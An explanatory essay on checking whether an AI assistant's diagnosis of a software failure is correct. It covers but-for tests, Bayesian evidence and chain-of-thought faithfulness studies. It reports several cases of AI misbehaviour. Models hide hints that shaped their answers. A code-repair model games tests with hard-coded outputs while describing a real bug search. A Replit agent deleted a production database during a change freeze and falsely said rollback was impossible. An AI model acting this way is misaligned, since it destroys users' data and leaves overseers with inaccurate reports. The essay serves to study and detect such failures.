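# How to tell whether an AI assistant has found the real cause of a failure

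## What a root-cause claim says, and what would support it

Root-cause analysis is a family of methods for finding out why a failure happened and how to prevent it from happening again. Hospitals adopted these methods from aviation and nuclear power, and software engineers use them when a website goes down or a payment system starts rejecting valid cards. *Root causes and fields of action to address unplanned hospitalisation*, a study of hospital admissions from long-term care, follows a common four-step version: collecting the data, charting the events and conditions that led to the failure, identifying the root causes, and recommending changes.

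Engineers now also ask AI assistants why a failure happened, such as why a website went down. The assistant, a program built around a large language model with access to the company's systems, answers in ordinary prose and names a cause. This claim about what caused a particular failure is a diagnosis, and however well it reads, it is a hypothesis until somebody tests it. An engineer might believe it because the assistant explained its reasoning, because the assistant sounded sure, because a second model agreed, or because somebody made the failure come and go at will. These reasons differ greatly in strength, and weighing any of them requires knowing what the diagnosis claims.

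### Raw records, and what an assistant does with them

Most of the evidence in a software failure consists of raw records, the data a system writes as events occur. Logs are time-stamped lines of text, one per event. Metrics are numbers sampled at intervals, such as requests per second or memory in use. A request trace records one request's path through a system's services and the time it spent in each. Version history lists every change to code and settings, with its author and time. A colleague's summary in a chat channel is not a raw record, because the colleague has already chosen what to include based on what they thought mattered.

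In a typical design, the assistant receives an alert or a question, searches the logs for the relevant period, fetches a few metrics, opens a request trace or two, reads the results, searches again, and writes its answer. Systems differ in the data they read. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of language models in log analysis, lists several that read logs, metrics and request traces together and others that read logs alone. It also covers work on cloud incidents that starts from the titles and summaries of incident reports rather than raw records.

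The systems in that review also return different kinds of answers. RCLAgent returns the component at fault, Flow-of-Action adds the type of fault, and ScalaLog describes the cause in free text. An engineer who is given only the component can see where to look, but not what would have happened if that component had behaved differently, which is usually what she wants to know.

### A constructed incident

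Suppose an online shop releases a new version of its software at 14:00, and the release cuts the checkout service's database connection pool from 50 connections to 10. A connection pool is a fixed set of open database connections that requests borrow and return. When all of them are in use, new requests wait, and they fail if they reach a time limit. At 14:02 a backup job starts on the same database. From 14:03, one in six checkout requests fails. An engineer asks the AI assistant why, and it says, "The release caused it."

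There are two other possible explanations besides the release alone. The backup alone may have caused the failure, by slowing the database so much that some requests would have timed out even with fifty connections. Or the failure may have required both the release and the backup, if ten connections are enough at the database's normal speed and fifty are enough during a backup, but ten are too few during a backup.

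The engineer has the failure rate but none of the figures behind it, and can't tell from the rate alone whether the release, the backup or both together caused the failures. The average number of busy connections equals the number of requests per second multiplied by the seconds each request holds its connection. Suppose checkout gets 120 requests a second and each holds a connection for 0.1 seconds, so that twelve connections are busy on average. A pool of fifty can handle that, but a pool of ten can serve only ten-twelfths of the demand, so one request in six fails because of the release alone. Now suppose checkout gets 80 requests a second and the backup lengthens each hold from 0.1 to 0.15 seconds. Demand rises from eight connections to twelve, and one request in six again fails with a pool of ten, this time because of the release and the backup together. If the backup alone pushes one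 request in six past its time limit, the failure rate is the same whatever the size of the pool. These estimates are rough because they ignore the way requests bunch, but they show that all three explanations are consistent with a failure rate of one in six.

### Three claims in one sentence

"The release caused it" can carry three different claims, and people slide between them without noticing.

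The weakest claim is involvement, meaning that a component took part in the failure or sat somewhere on the propagation path, the chain of effects from the cause to the observed symptom. The checkout service is involved on any account of the incident, since the requests fail there. Necessity is the stronger claim that the failure would not have happened without a given condition. Prevention is the claim that correcting the condition will keep the failure from returning. A root cause has to satisfy both necessity and prevention, and one failure may have several root causes.

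Fixing something that was necessary for a failure often doesn't prevent the failure from happening again. Suppose a factory machine stops because a fuse blew. The fuse blew because the machine was overloaded, the overload came from a dry bearing, the bearing was dry because the oil pump had a worn shaft, and the shaft was worn because metal scrap could get into the pump. Every link was necessary for the stoppage, but a new fuse will keep the machine running only until it blows too, and a new pump will last only until scrap wears it out.

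*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes a patient who received the wrong lens in a routine cataract operation. The investigators found that there were two lenses in the operating room, that an assistant had brought in the wrong one, and that a double check had failed. Their plan stressed the surgeon's own responsibility for choosing the lens, and added training, better documentation and a poster. A year later, another patient at the same hospital got the wrong lens, this time picked by the surgeon. The investigators may well have been right that the first error required both the second lens and the failed check, but their remedy did not prevent the same kind of error from happening again.

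A failure can come back even when the diagnosis was right, because the fix was weak or never made. Peerally and colleagues cite estimates that hospitals carry out only 45% to 70% of the actions their investigations recommend, and *Hospital managers’ experiences of conducting a root cause analysis* reports a finding by Kellogg and colleagues that most of the proposed solutions were weak and unlikely to prevent future mistakes. Before marking the diagnosis wrong, someone has to check whether the condition it named was corrected.

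### The counterfactual test

The standard test of whether a condition was necessary for a failure is to ask whether the failure would have happened without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, it is by far the dominant explicit test of factual cause in Anglo-American criminal law and the law of civil wrongs. In 1973, the philosopher David Lewis based a theory of causation on the same idea, defining a cause as something that makes a difference compared with what would have happened without it.

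Why-because analysis, an accident-investigation method, applies the test to each causal link. The investigator draws a graph in which each node is a factor and each arrow runs from a cause to its effect, then asks of each arrow whether the effect could have occurred without the cause. If it could not, the cause is a necessary causal factor and the arrow stays. In *Why-Because Analysis*, Sanders illustrates the method with a collision between an interurban train and the Indian Pacific, a long-distance train in Australia. The graph shows thirteen factors behind the crash. They include a failed signal, a failed phone link, a signaller who believed the track ahead was clear and gave permission to enter it, and a driver who believed the same and went in at up to 50 km/h when he should have used extreme caution.

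Taken literally, Sanders's "could" is too strict, because checkout could always have failed at 14:03 for some unrelated reason. But Sanders draws on Lewis, who asks what *would* have happened, and an engineer can at least try to answer that.

Lewis's counterfactual test for causes includes a rule about how to imagine the change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that Lewis holds the past fixed up to about the moment of the change and lets events run on from there. Suppose an exhausted pool sets off an alarm and also makes requests fail. If we imagine the alarm away under this rule, the pool is still exhausted and the requests still fail, so the alarm did not cause the failures. The rule excludes the argument that without the alarm the pool could not have been exhausted and the requests would have gone through, because that argument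 runs backwards from an effect to its cause and then forwards again. An error message that appears beside every failed request looks like a cause, but it is often another effect of the same cause.

Five requests in six succeed during the checkout incident, so none of its conditions guarantees that a given request will fail. For causes that work by chance, Lewis asks whether the effect would have been much less probable without them. By that test, the release is a cause if the failure rate would have been far below one in six without it, and the same goes for the backup.

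#### Several conditions, each necessary

Here is how the three explanations answer it.

| Explanation | Without the release, would checkout have failed at this rate? | Without the backup? |
|---|---|---|
| Release alone | No | Yes |
| Backup alone | Yes | No |
| Both together | No | No |

The release passes the but-for test in two of the three rows. If the failure required both the release and the backup, an assistant that says "the release caused it" is correct but has omitted the backup, which was equally a cause. Such a claim can be enough in law, because courts commonly hold each person fully liable when several people's acts were each necessary for a harm. It is less useful to an engineer, because the omission affects what she does next.

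Why-because analysis has a second test that catches the omission. Sanders tells the investigator to list the causes of an effect, then ask whether the effect must occur when all of them are present. If the release and the backup together caused the failure, a list containing only the release fails this test, because the same release would have done no harm without a backup. This sufficiency test complements the but-for test, which removes factors that don't belong on the list. An assistant that names a single cause has usually addressed only the but-for question, if it has addressed either. The direct way to fill in the table is to re-run the failure with one condition changed.

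#### Two causes, each sufficient

The but-for test gives wrong answers when a failure has more than one cause and each would have been enough to produce it. Suppose a service cannot reach its database because somebody misspelled the database's address in the settings and, independently, the password has expired. Fixing either fault alone would not have prevented the failure, so by this test neither fault is a cause.

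Philosophers call this overdetermination, and they usually handle it by asking about sets of conditions. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) describes a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set. The misspelling and the ordinary workings of the network are together enough to break the connection, but the rest of that set is not enough without the misspelling. The misspelling therefore counts as a cause, and by the same reasoning so does the password. The structural-equations approach, which writes each event as a function of the events that feed into it, reaches the same result by setting the other fault to "absent" and then applying the but-for question: would the connection still have failed without this fault?

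So if fixing one thing brings no improvement, that thing may still be part of the cause. An engineer who corrects the spelling, sees the same outage, and puts the old spelling back has undone half of the repair.

A related case is pre-emption, where one cause produces the failure before another can. If the password expired at noon and somebody misspelled the address at one o'clock, the expired password caused the noon outage and the misspelling played no part in starting it. Courts hold whoever is responsible for the pre-empting cause liable, and not whoever is responsible for the pre-empted one, but restoring the service requires correcting both.

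### Whether there is such a thing as "the" root cause

Peerally and colleagues argue that the first problem with root cause analysis is its name, which implies that investigators can find one cause or a handful. They think it also encourages a simple linear story, when an account of interacting contributions would be more accurate and more useful. They say some popular techniques make this worse, such as the "five whys", in which the investigator keeps asking why until the chain of answers seems deep enough. They also describe teams that stop at "a cause of mutual convenience", which leaves out whatever the organisation would rather not fix.

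I say more than the name is at stake here only in one respect: the choice among causes is real.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on counterfactual theories of causation, a gardener and the Queen both fail to water someone's flowers, which would have lived if either had watered them. Nearly everyone blames the gardener. He was supposed to water them and the Queen was not, so his omission seems abnormal. Lewis's view was that both omissions are causes and that we mention the one that matters for our purposes. People probably do something similar when they look at an outage. Engineers are used to suspecting changes, and a release is a change, so they readily think of the release even when a backup contributed as much to the outage.

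The objection applies much more to the word "the" in "the root cause" than to the method. *Root causes and fields of action* states as a premise of root-cause analysis that a critical event comes from several causes that added up. More importantly, a claim about one condition can be tested however many others there were. For example, checkout either would or would not have failed with the pool left at 50, whichever cause people choose to emphasize.

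Whether a causal claim holds depends on the alternative, so the claim needs to state it. The same encyclopedia entry describes Suzy, who steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill from an allergy. Her theft made her ill compared with leaving the shop with nothing, but not compared with paying for the cake. "The release caused it" also leaves the alternative unstated. The alternative might be no release at all, the same release with the pool left at 50, or the same release with the pool cut to 30 instead of 10. An engineer who wants a diagnosis she can test should ask the assistant to name both the condition and what to compare it with.

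### How much an observation is worth

Suppose the assistant supports its diagnosis with the timing: the failures began three minutes after the release. Bayes' rule gives a way to say how much that is worth. In its odds form it reads

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds on a diagnosis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is how probable the observation is if the diagnosis is true, divided by how probable it is if the diagnosis is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio much larger or smaller than 1 changes them a lot.

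Suppose the three explanations for the checkout incident start out equally probable, so the odds on "release alone" are 1 to 2, or 0.5. A release often reaches a company's machines one after another, and requests wait before they fail, so a three-minute delay would be unremarkable, and the probability of an onset at 14:03 under "release alone" might be 20%. A backup that started at 14:02 could easily start causing trouble a minute later, with or without the smaller pool, so the probability might be 25% under each of the other two explanations. These figures are guesses, but no reasonable guess would put them far apart. The likelihood ratio is 0.20/0.25 = 0.8, which lowers the odds to 0.4 and the probability of "release alone" from 33% to 29%. The timing therefore barely separates the three explanations, and it counts slightly against the assistant's.

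Timing probably feels so much stronger than that because people compare the release with coincidence. If some unrelated fault was equally likely to strike in any minute of the day, the chance of an onset in that particular minute was 1 in 1,440, and 20% is nearly 300 times as much. So the onset is excellent evidence that *something* around 14:00 mattered, but it doesn't show which thing, because the release and the backup both fit. Had the failures begun at 14:01, before the backup started, the timing would have all but eliminated both rivals to the release. That would have been discriminating evidence, an observation that the rival explanations predict differently.

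The odds an engineer gives a diagnosis before seeing an observation are often rough guesses, and two engineers may start from different ones. The likelihood ratio is still useful because estimating it requires considering how likely the observation would be if the diagnosis were wrong, which people tend to overlook when a diagnosis is persuasive. It also helps prevent counting the same evidence twice. Ratios from separate observations multiply, but each must be estimated given the observations already counted, so two hundred log lines that report the same timeout provide little more evidence than one.

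### Enough for what?

How probable a diagnosis has to be depends on what someone means to do about it. Medicine worked this out for treatment under uncertainty, and the result carries over. Let *p* be the probability that the diagnosis is right, *B* the gain from acting if it is right, and *C* the loss from acting if it is wrong, both measured against doing nothing. Acting brings an expected gain of *pB* and an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*C*. The gain is the larger when

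*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the same threshold as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *H* is harm, and credits it to the physicians Pauker and Kassirer.

The shop could roll back to the previous version. If the release was to blame, this stops the lost sales. If not, the shop loses a few minutes and delays some new features. With *B* = 9 and *C* = 1, the threshold is 10%. The shop could also close the case and remove its other safeguards, such as a rule that keeps backups away from busy hours. This saves a little upkeep if the diagnosis is right, but leaves the shop exposed to another outage if it is wrong. With *B* = 1 and *C* = 9, the threshold is 90%.

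Rolling back the release and closing the case also rest on different claims. A rollback helps if the release was necessary for the failure, which is true under "release alone" and "both together". After the timing evidence, those two explanations have a combined probability of about 64%. That is far above 10%, so the engineer should roll back now, even though she doesn't yet know which explanation is true. Closing the case makes sense only if the backup played no part, and the probability of "release alone" is 29%.

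Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the rule misleads when a disease is defined to include the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent, because that outcome then enters both the probability and the benefit. A similar mistake is possible with a root-cause claim. If "the diagnosis is right" means that the correction will prevent the failure from recurring, then *p* already reflects any doubt about whether the correction works, and lowering *B* for the same doubt counts it twice.

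The threshold also shows when more evidence is worth having. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) argue that a doctor should withhold treatment when the probability of disease is low, treat at once when it is high, and test first when it is in between. A National Academies Press volume gives the example of an exercise test that leaves the probability of disease at 0.98 if the result is abnormal and 0.76 if it is normal. If the doctor would treat at either probability, the test cannot change her decision. For the shop, another hour with the logs before the rollback would also be wasted if every likely result left the probability well above 10%. To close the case, the engineer needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 22.5, which would raise the odds from 0.4 to the 9 to 1 that a 90% threshold requires. The assistant has so far offered nothing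 close to that.

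## The assistant's own account of its reasoning

Suppose the engineer asks the assistant to explain its diagnosis, and it writes: "The 14:00 release cut the connection pool from 50 to 10. At current traffic, checkout keeps about twelve connections busy, so requests had to wait for a free connection, and about one in six timed out." This is a reasoning account, the text in which a model describes how it reached its answer. It gives a mechanism and the arithmetic is correct, so most readers would trust the diagnosis more after reading it.

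Whether readers should trust the account depends on two things that are easy to confuse. One is faithfulness, or how accurately the account reports what produced the answer. The other is how well it supports the cause it names, however the assistant arrived at that cause. Perhaps the assistant settled on the release because a colleague had typed "must be the release" in the incident channel, and only later came up with the pool argument. The account would then be unfaithful, but the pool argument could still be right. An account that read "I chose the release because releases usually cause outages" might be faithful but a poor argument.

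An engineer who only wants checkout to work might reasonably ignore faithfulness and judge the argument. But if the colleague's hunch influenced the assistant and the account leaves it out, she'll count the hunch twice, because she'll think the colleague and the assistant reached the same conclusion independently. Faithfulness also matters a great deal when the assistant itself is what failed.

### The hint test

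Nobody can confidently read a model's reasons from its internal computation, so researchers plant a known influence and check whether the model's account mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) did this with 12 open-weight reasoning models, which have public parameters and write out their working before they answer. Young used 498 multiple-choice questions from two standard sets, one covering 57 academic subjects and the other graduate-level science.

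Each model first answered the plain question, then answered it again with a hint pointing to a wrong option that Young had picked at random. Young attributed the wrong answer to a Stanford professor in one kind of hint, and to the model itself in an earlier conversation in another. Three other kinds put it in a fake answer key, a note about the automatic grader or a leaked database. A sixth kind only reordered the options. Young counted a hint as having influenced the model if the answer changed to the hinted one. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged only those cases, checking whether the account acknowledged relying on the hint.

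The written hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about a third of the time, and the accounts acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was not clearly related to model size. The type of hint mattered about as much as the model. Accounts acknowledged the leaked answer key 79.4% of the time, the hint from the professor 53.9%, and the model's own supposed earlier answer only 35.5%. The last two rates are worrying for incident work, where an assistant often reads a senior engineer's guess or its own earlier diagnosis.

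These percentages depend heavily on how the researcher measures. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test in 2025 and, as Young reports, found acknowledgment in only 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, but Young's hints were more explicit, the judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgment, and the model behind the online service may have changed in between. Changing the grader also changes the result. A procedure that accepted any matching phrase, and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models, put the overall rate at 82.6% instead of 69.7%, and the rate for the professor hint at 97.3% instead of 53.9%. It seems that most of these accounts mention the professor, but in many the judge could not find that the answer depended on the hint.

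The measure of influence is also somewhat noisy, because Young ran each question only once per condition. A model whose answer varied from run to run could have chosen the hinted option by chance, in which case there was no influence for it to report.

The hints in this test were all wrong, whereas a colleague's suggestion during an outage is often right. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, working through 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If that carries over to diagnosis, the assistant's account is least likely to mention an influence when that influence helped. The omission doesn't harm the diagnosis, but it makes the assistant look more independent than it was.

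An engineer can run a crude version of the test herself by removing the colleague's message, asking again in a fresh session, and checking whether the assistant still names the release. If it doesn't, the message probably influenced the original answer in a way the assistant left out of its account.

### What reaches the final answer

Reasoning models write a long working text and then an answer for the user. Young's judge read the working text, but many users see only the answer, where far less of the hints' influence shows up. Young searched both texts for words tied to each hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized", and found them in about 87.5% of the working texts and 28.6% of the answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B used such words in 93.0% of its working texts and in none of its answers.

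In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young sorted 10,506 influenced cases from the same experiment by where the hint words appeared:

| Where the account mentions the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Working text only | 55.4% |
| Working text and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Young describes the gap as models suppressing in the answer what they acknowledge in the working, and the table does show that when the two differ, the answer is almost always the one that leaves out the influence. But the answer format explains a good part of the gap. The prompt told the models to select exactly one option, and in most of the cases Young examined from the models with the widest gaps, the answer was a single letter, which left no room to mention a professor. A diagnosis in prose does have room to mention what influenced it, so the 28.6% probably can't be applied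 unchanged to incident reports.

Counting keywords also misses some acknowledgments and counts others that aren't there. A model that writes "the person asking seems to know the subject" has acknowledged the hint without using any listed word. The lists also contain ordinary words such as "source", "consistent" and "evaluation", which can appear in text unrelated to the hint, and this is more likely in a working text of several thousand words than in a short answer. About 6.5% of the replies hit a length limit, which may have cut off an acknowledgment.

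The individual cases are more troubling than the totals. Young read more than 60 of them, and in some the answer contained an argument that was missing from the working. One question concerned diabetic patients with urinary catheters. DeepSeek-R1's working included the point that high blood sugar encourages bacteria, which supported one option, but the hint was for another, that these patients get less mineral crust on their catheters. The model gave the hinted option as its answer, on the grounds that diabetics pass more dilute urine and so fewer minerals are available to form a crust. None of that was in the working. A reader who saw only the answer would have had no reason to suspect that this plausible explanation came after the conclusion.

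The checkout account also offers a plausible mechanism, but an engineer who sees only the final text cannot tell whether that mechanism led to the diagnosis or was added later. Reading the working helps, but the working is also generated text. In 11.8% of Young's cases, neither the working nor the final text contained a hint word.

### Cutting or altering the account

Researchers can also cut off a model's written reasoning partway, or insert a mistake into it, and have the model answer from there. If the answer never changes, the model did not need the missing or damaged part to produce it. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023 and, according to Young's summary, found that the answer depended on the reasoning much more for some tasks than for others.

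It helps to be precise about what such a test measures, and Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, offer definitions. Write *P* for the prompt, *C* for the account and *A* for the answer. They require three properties of a faithful account:

- It is sufficient if the account nearly settles the answer, so that the uncertainty left over, the entropy *H*(*A* | *C*), is low.
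- It is complete if the prompt reveals almost nothing further about the answer once the account is known. In symbols, the conditional mutual information *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) is close to zero.
- It is necessary if changing the account would change the answer.

An account can have one of these properties and lack another. The colleague's "must be the release" would violate completeness, because it is in the prompt and affects the answer but never appears in the account. The hint test checks for this kind of violation. Cutting and altering the text tests necessity, which reading alone can't establish because it is a claim about what would happen if the text were different.

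Jia and colleagues measured necessity by blocking the model from reading its own account while it answered, then computing how much its probabilities over the possible answers shifted. They compared two models on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four judge models rated Qwen3-8B as acknowledging the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. By the blocking measure, however, Qwen3-8B depended less on its account than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B did. Measures based on entropy, and on how sensitive the answer was to small changes in each part of the text, gave the same ranking as the judges.

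One possible reason for the reversal is that a model may get the answer directly from the prompt even when its account is accurate. A person who can correctly explain why 12 × 12 is 144 doesn't need the explanation to produce the answer. So an answer that stays the same after the account is corrupted is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it looks, and a single faithfulness score for a model is hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

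Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use a test closer to what an engineer wants from an explanation. A second model reads a question, the first model's answer and its account of its reasoning, then predicts what the first model would answer if the question were changed. They compare these predictions with those of a reader that saw the answer without the account. If the account doesn't improve the predictions, it explains little about how the model behaves. They found that, before special training, larger models were no more faithful on this test than smaller ones. Training for the test improved the detection of planted cues by 35 points, but predictions about ordinary changes to the question by only 2 points. It is evidently much easier to teach a model to mention the influences that researchers thought of than to teach it to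 explain itself in general.

A model's account of how it fixed a bug can be misleading. Jia and colleagues trained models to repair faulty code and rewarded them when the code passed a visible set of tests. A model can pass these tests by writing a table of the expected outputs, then describe a genuine search for the bug in its account. Their changes to the training made such shortcuts easier to see in the account. An engineer who asks why a test fails and gets back a passing test with a sensible explanation should still read the code.

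### Whether the account makes a good case

The quality of an assistant's argument is a separate matter from where its answer came from. For software failures, the most direct evidence on that quality comes from *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wanted to test language models' reasoning about failures in isolation, so they removed most of the other work involved in a real diagnosis. Instead of searching raw logs, the models received alerts that the researchers had already extracted from logs, metrics and request traces, along with a map of the system's components and their dependencies.

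The failures all had known causes and came from two public collections: 152 from a test system called MicroSS and 148 from Online Boutique, a demonstration shop with more components and more kinds of fault. Riddell and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 3 billion to 104 billion parameters. In some runs, the model received everything at once and was asked for a diagnosis. In others, it could explore the map with simple tools, either step by step or by following a plan it had drawn up at the start. In every run, the model had to return three ranked hypotheses, each with a component, a type of fault, a propagation path and a justification. The 48,000 runs took 228 days of computing time.

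The models did poorly. The best result on MicroSS was 36% of cases with the right component and fault type among the three hypotheses, and the best on Online Boutique was just under 9%. Random guessing would have scored 6% and 0.4%, respectively.

A propagation path can be coherent and still start from the wrong fault. Riddell and colleagues checked whether each path followed connections that exist in the system. When Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, explored Online Boutique step by step, it gave such a path in 73% of cases but named the right component and fault in under 2%.

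More evidence didn't always improve the models' reasoning either. Withholding the metrics made them less accurate at finding the faulty component, typically by 7 to 15 points, and withholding the logs made them less accurate at identifying the type of fault. But withholding the request traces often raised accuracy. The traces produced many noisy alerts, and the models tended to focus on which service had called which and neglect other relationships, such as which machine a service runs on.

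#### Sixteen ways to reason badly

Riddell and colleagues read 30 of the models' outputs, drafted a list of reasoning failures, and revised it over seven rounds, reading 20 more outputs in each. The final list has 16 kinds of failure. Some are specific to diagnosis, such as blaming the component where the symptom appeared instead of the one where it began. Others are general errors, such as inventing evidence, getting the order of events wrong or contradicting an earlier statement. The rest concern how the model investigates, such as repeating steps without making progress.

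An LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-5, then graded 3,073 complete accounts, including the models' intermediate steps and tool calls. The average account contained between four and five of the 16 failures, or slightly more than five when the model had explored step by step. Four kinds went most clearly with wrong answers. In the checkout incident, they might look like this:

| Failure | How it might appear at checkout |
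|---|---|
| Anchoring | The assistant settles on the release in its first step and never looks at the backup. |
| Stalling | It announces three times that it will fetch the database's response times, and never fetches them. |
| Arbitrary choice of evidence | It quotes the timeouts after 14:03 and ignores the figures from before the release. |
| Failure to update | It finds that the database slowed down at 14:02 and still writes that the backup had no effect. |

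When an account had one of these flaws, the share of correct answers was at least 15 percentage points lower, and at least 45% lower in relative terms, than when that flaw was absent. For instance, if 40% of accounts without anchoring led to the right answer, at most 22% of accounts with it would have done so. Seeing such a flaw is a stronger sign that the answer is wrong than not seeing it is that the answer is right, since in this example even accounts without anchoring are wrong 60% of the time.

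The association doesn't show that anchoring caused the wrong answers. A confusing failure may lead a model both to stick with its first idea and to get the cause wrong. If so, correcting the anchoring would help less than you would expect from the numbers.

Some reasoning failures, such as relying on weak evidence or blaming the component that showed the symptom, appeared to go with correct answers because of how the experiment was scored. Every run had to produce three hypotheses, even if the model had grounds for only one. Riddell and colleagues counted a run as correct if any of the three was right, and as flawed if any of the three contained the failure. So a model could put the right cause first, add two badly supported guesses, and be marked both correct and flawed. An assistant asked for its "top three causes" is likely to pad its list in the same way.

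#### How far to trust the grading

The whole analysis rests on GPT-5 having spotted the failures correctly. Two of the authors checked 30 of the graded accounts, and the paper reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.92. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ the share expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, so 0.92 is very high. But Riddell and colleagues don't state whether it measures the two authors' agreement with each other or with GPT-5. If it measures their agreement with each other, it shows that the definitions are clear enough for two people to apply them alike, but not how well GPT-5 applied them. Thirty accounts out of 3,073 is also a small sample for 16 kinds of failure, some of them rare.

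The models are a bigger limitation for anyone using an assistant now. Riddell and colleagues chose models that a company could run on its own machines for privacy, and none of the six was among the strongest of 2026. Stronger models may well stall less and find the right cause more often, so the 36% and the average number of failures are not forecasts for them. The list of failures should stay useful for longer, because it describes ways an argument about causes can go wrong, and a human investigator could make nearly all the same mistakes.

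### When the assistant explains its own failure

Sometimes the assistant itself is what failed. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders called SaaStr, was building an application with an AI coding agent from the company Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a freeze on all changes. When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had run commands without authorization, panicked when its queries came back empty, and gone against an explicit instruction to wait for human approval.

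According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin wrote that the agent also told him a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Fortune says he recovered the data manually, but both reports agree that he got it back. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start documentation described rollback as covering database changes, so checking the documentation would have cast doubt on the agent's claim.

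Lemkin later told Fortune that in hindsight he would have challenged even the agent's statement that it had deleted the database, and would have found the statement was wrong. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the agent had deleted production data. The two remarks are hard to reconcile unless Lemkin meant that the data was always recoverable.

The agent's explanation of *why* it happened is harder to assess. Investigators can check the logs for which commands the agent ran and whether the queries came back empty, but nobody could confirm or refute from a log that it "panicked", which is what a person might say after such a mistake. The explanation also doesn't identify anything to correct. The changes Masad announced at Replit were an automatic separation between development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan without touching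 the code. The separation addresses a condition that passes the but-for test, since an agent that can't reach the production database can't delete it, whatever state it is in. The agent's explanation, as reported in the press, doesn't mention that condition.

This is roughly what one should expect, because an assistant asked why it did something produces new text from the conversation so far, and much of what it can draw on is also available to anyone else reading that conversation. It may have some advantage over an outsider. Hase and Potts cite work by Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own output for a given input better than another model could. But predicting its next answer is very different from reporting why it deleted a database, and the false claim about the rollback suggests that a fluent explanation can easily include things nobody has checked.

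People can also be wrong about whether data is lost. In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of a company called PocketOS. Tom's Hardware reports that the cloud provider, Railway, first said it could not recover the data but later restored it, apparently in full. Trying to restore the data is the way to check such a claim, whoever makes it.

### What the account adds at checkout

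Reasoning accounts can still be useful. Lemkin's case went as well as it did because the agent's claim about the rollback was specific enough to test. If an assistant says only "the release caused it", an engineer has nothing specific to check. The assistant's longer account gives her three claims to check: that the pool went from 50 to 10, that checkout keeps about twelve connections busy, and that requests timed out while waiting for a connection. If one of them is false, she can find out within minutes, whether or not the account faithfully describes the assistant's reasoning.

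Until someone checks it, the assistant's account is very weak evidence, because a language model can write a fluent paragraph about a wrong cause almost as easily as about a right one. Suppose the assistant would write an account this convincing 90% of the time when "release alone" is true and 85% of the time when it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06, which raises the odds on "release alone" from 0.4 to 0.42 and its probability from 29% to 30%.

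The account also never mentions the backup. This omission looks like anchoring, and it should make the engineer more suspicious of the word "release" on its own, though it doesn't rule out the release as the cause.

Even if all three claims are true, the cause could be the release alone or the release together with the backup, since twelve busy connections are consistent with both. The assistant's account gives that total but omits the request rate and how long requests held their connections, which are needed to distinguish the two explanations. The engineer should next ask the assistant how long requests were holding their connections before 14:02, and which record that figure comes from.

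## Stated confidence

The engineer asks the assistant how sure it is that the release alone caused the checkout failures, and it answers, "90%." She can use that figure as the probability to compare with her thresholds for rolling back the release and closing the case only if about nine in ten of the diagnoses this assistant states at 90% are right, which she can't learn from the figure itself.

### Where the figure comes from

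The simplest way to get a confidence figure is to ask for one. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), a paper on training models to reason about their uncertainty, uses a prompt that has the model answer the question, write down where the answer might be wrong, and then give a number between 0 and 1. The model generates this number as text, like the rest of its reply, and nothing forces it to match how often the model has been right in the past.

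A second source of confidence figures is the probability the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. If the answer is a single letter from A to D, the probabilities of the four letters can serve as confidence figures. This works less well for a diagnosis in prose, because "the 14:00 release" and "this afternoon's deployment" can name the same cause, which splits the probability between them. One workaround is to show the model its own diagnosis, ask whether it is true, and use the probability of the word "true" as the confidence figure.

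The third method is to ask the same question several times and use the share of answers that agree as the confidence. This measures how stable the answer is, so a model that makes the same mistake every time will score 100%.

These methods can give very different figures for the same model. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open-weight models on multiple-choice questions. For the chat version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, confidence differed from accuracy by 11 points on average when they read the token probabilities, and by 41 points when they asked the model for a percentage. Part of the difference arises because the model rated each of the four options in a separate question, so its percentages could add up to more than 100%, which token probabilities can't do.

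Often an engineer can only gauge an assistant's confidence by asking the assistant to state it. Matsnev (2026) points out in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* that most commercial services don't reveal token probabilities, and that repeating every step of a long investigation is slow and expensive.

### Calibration and ranking

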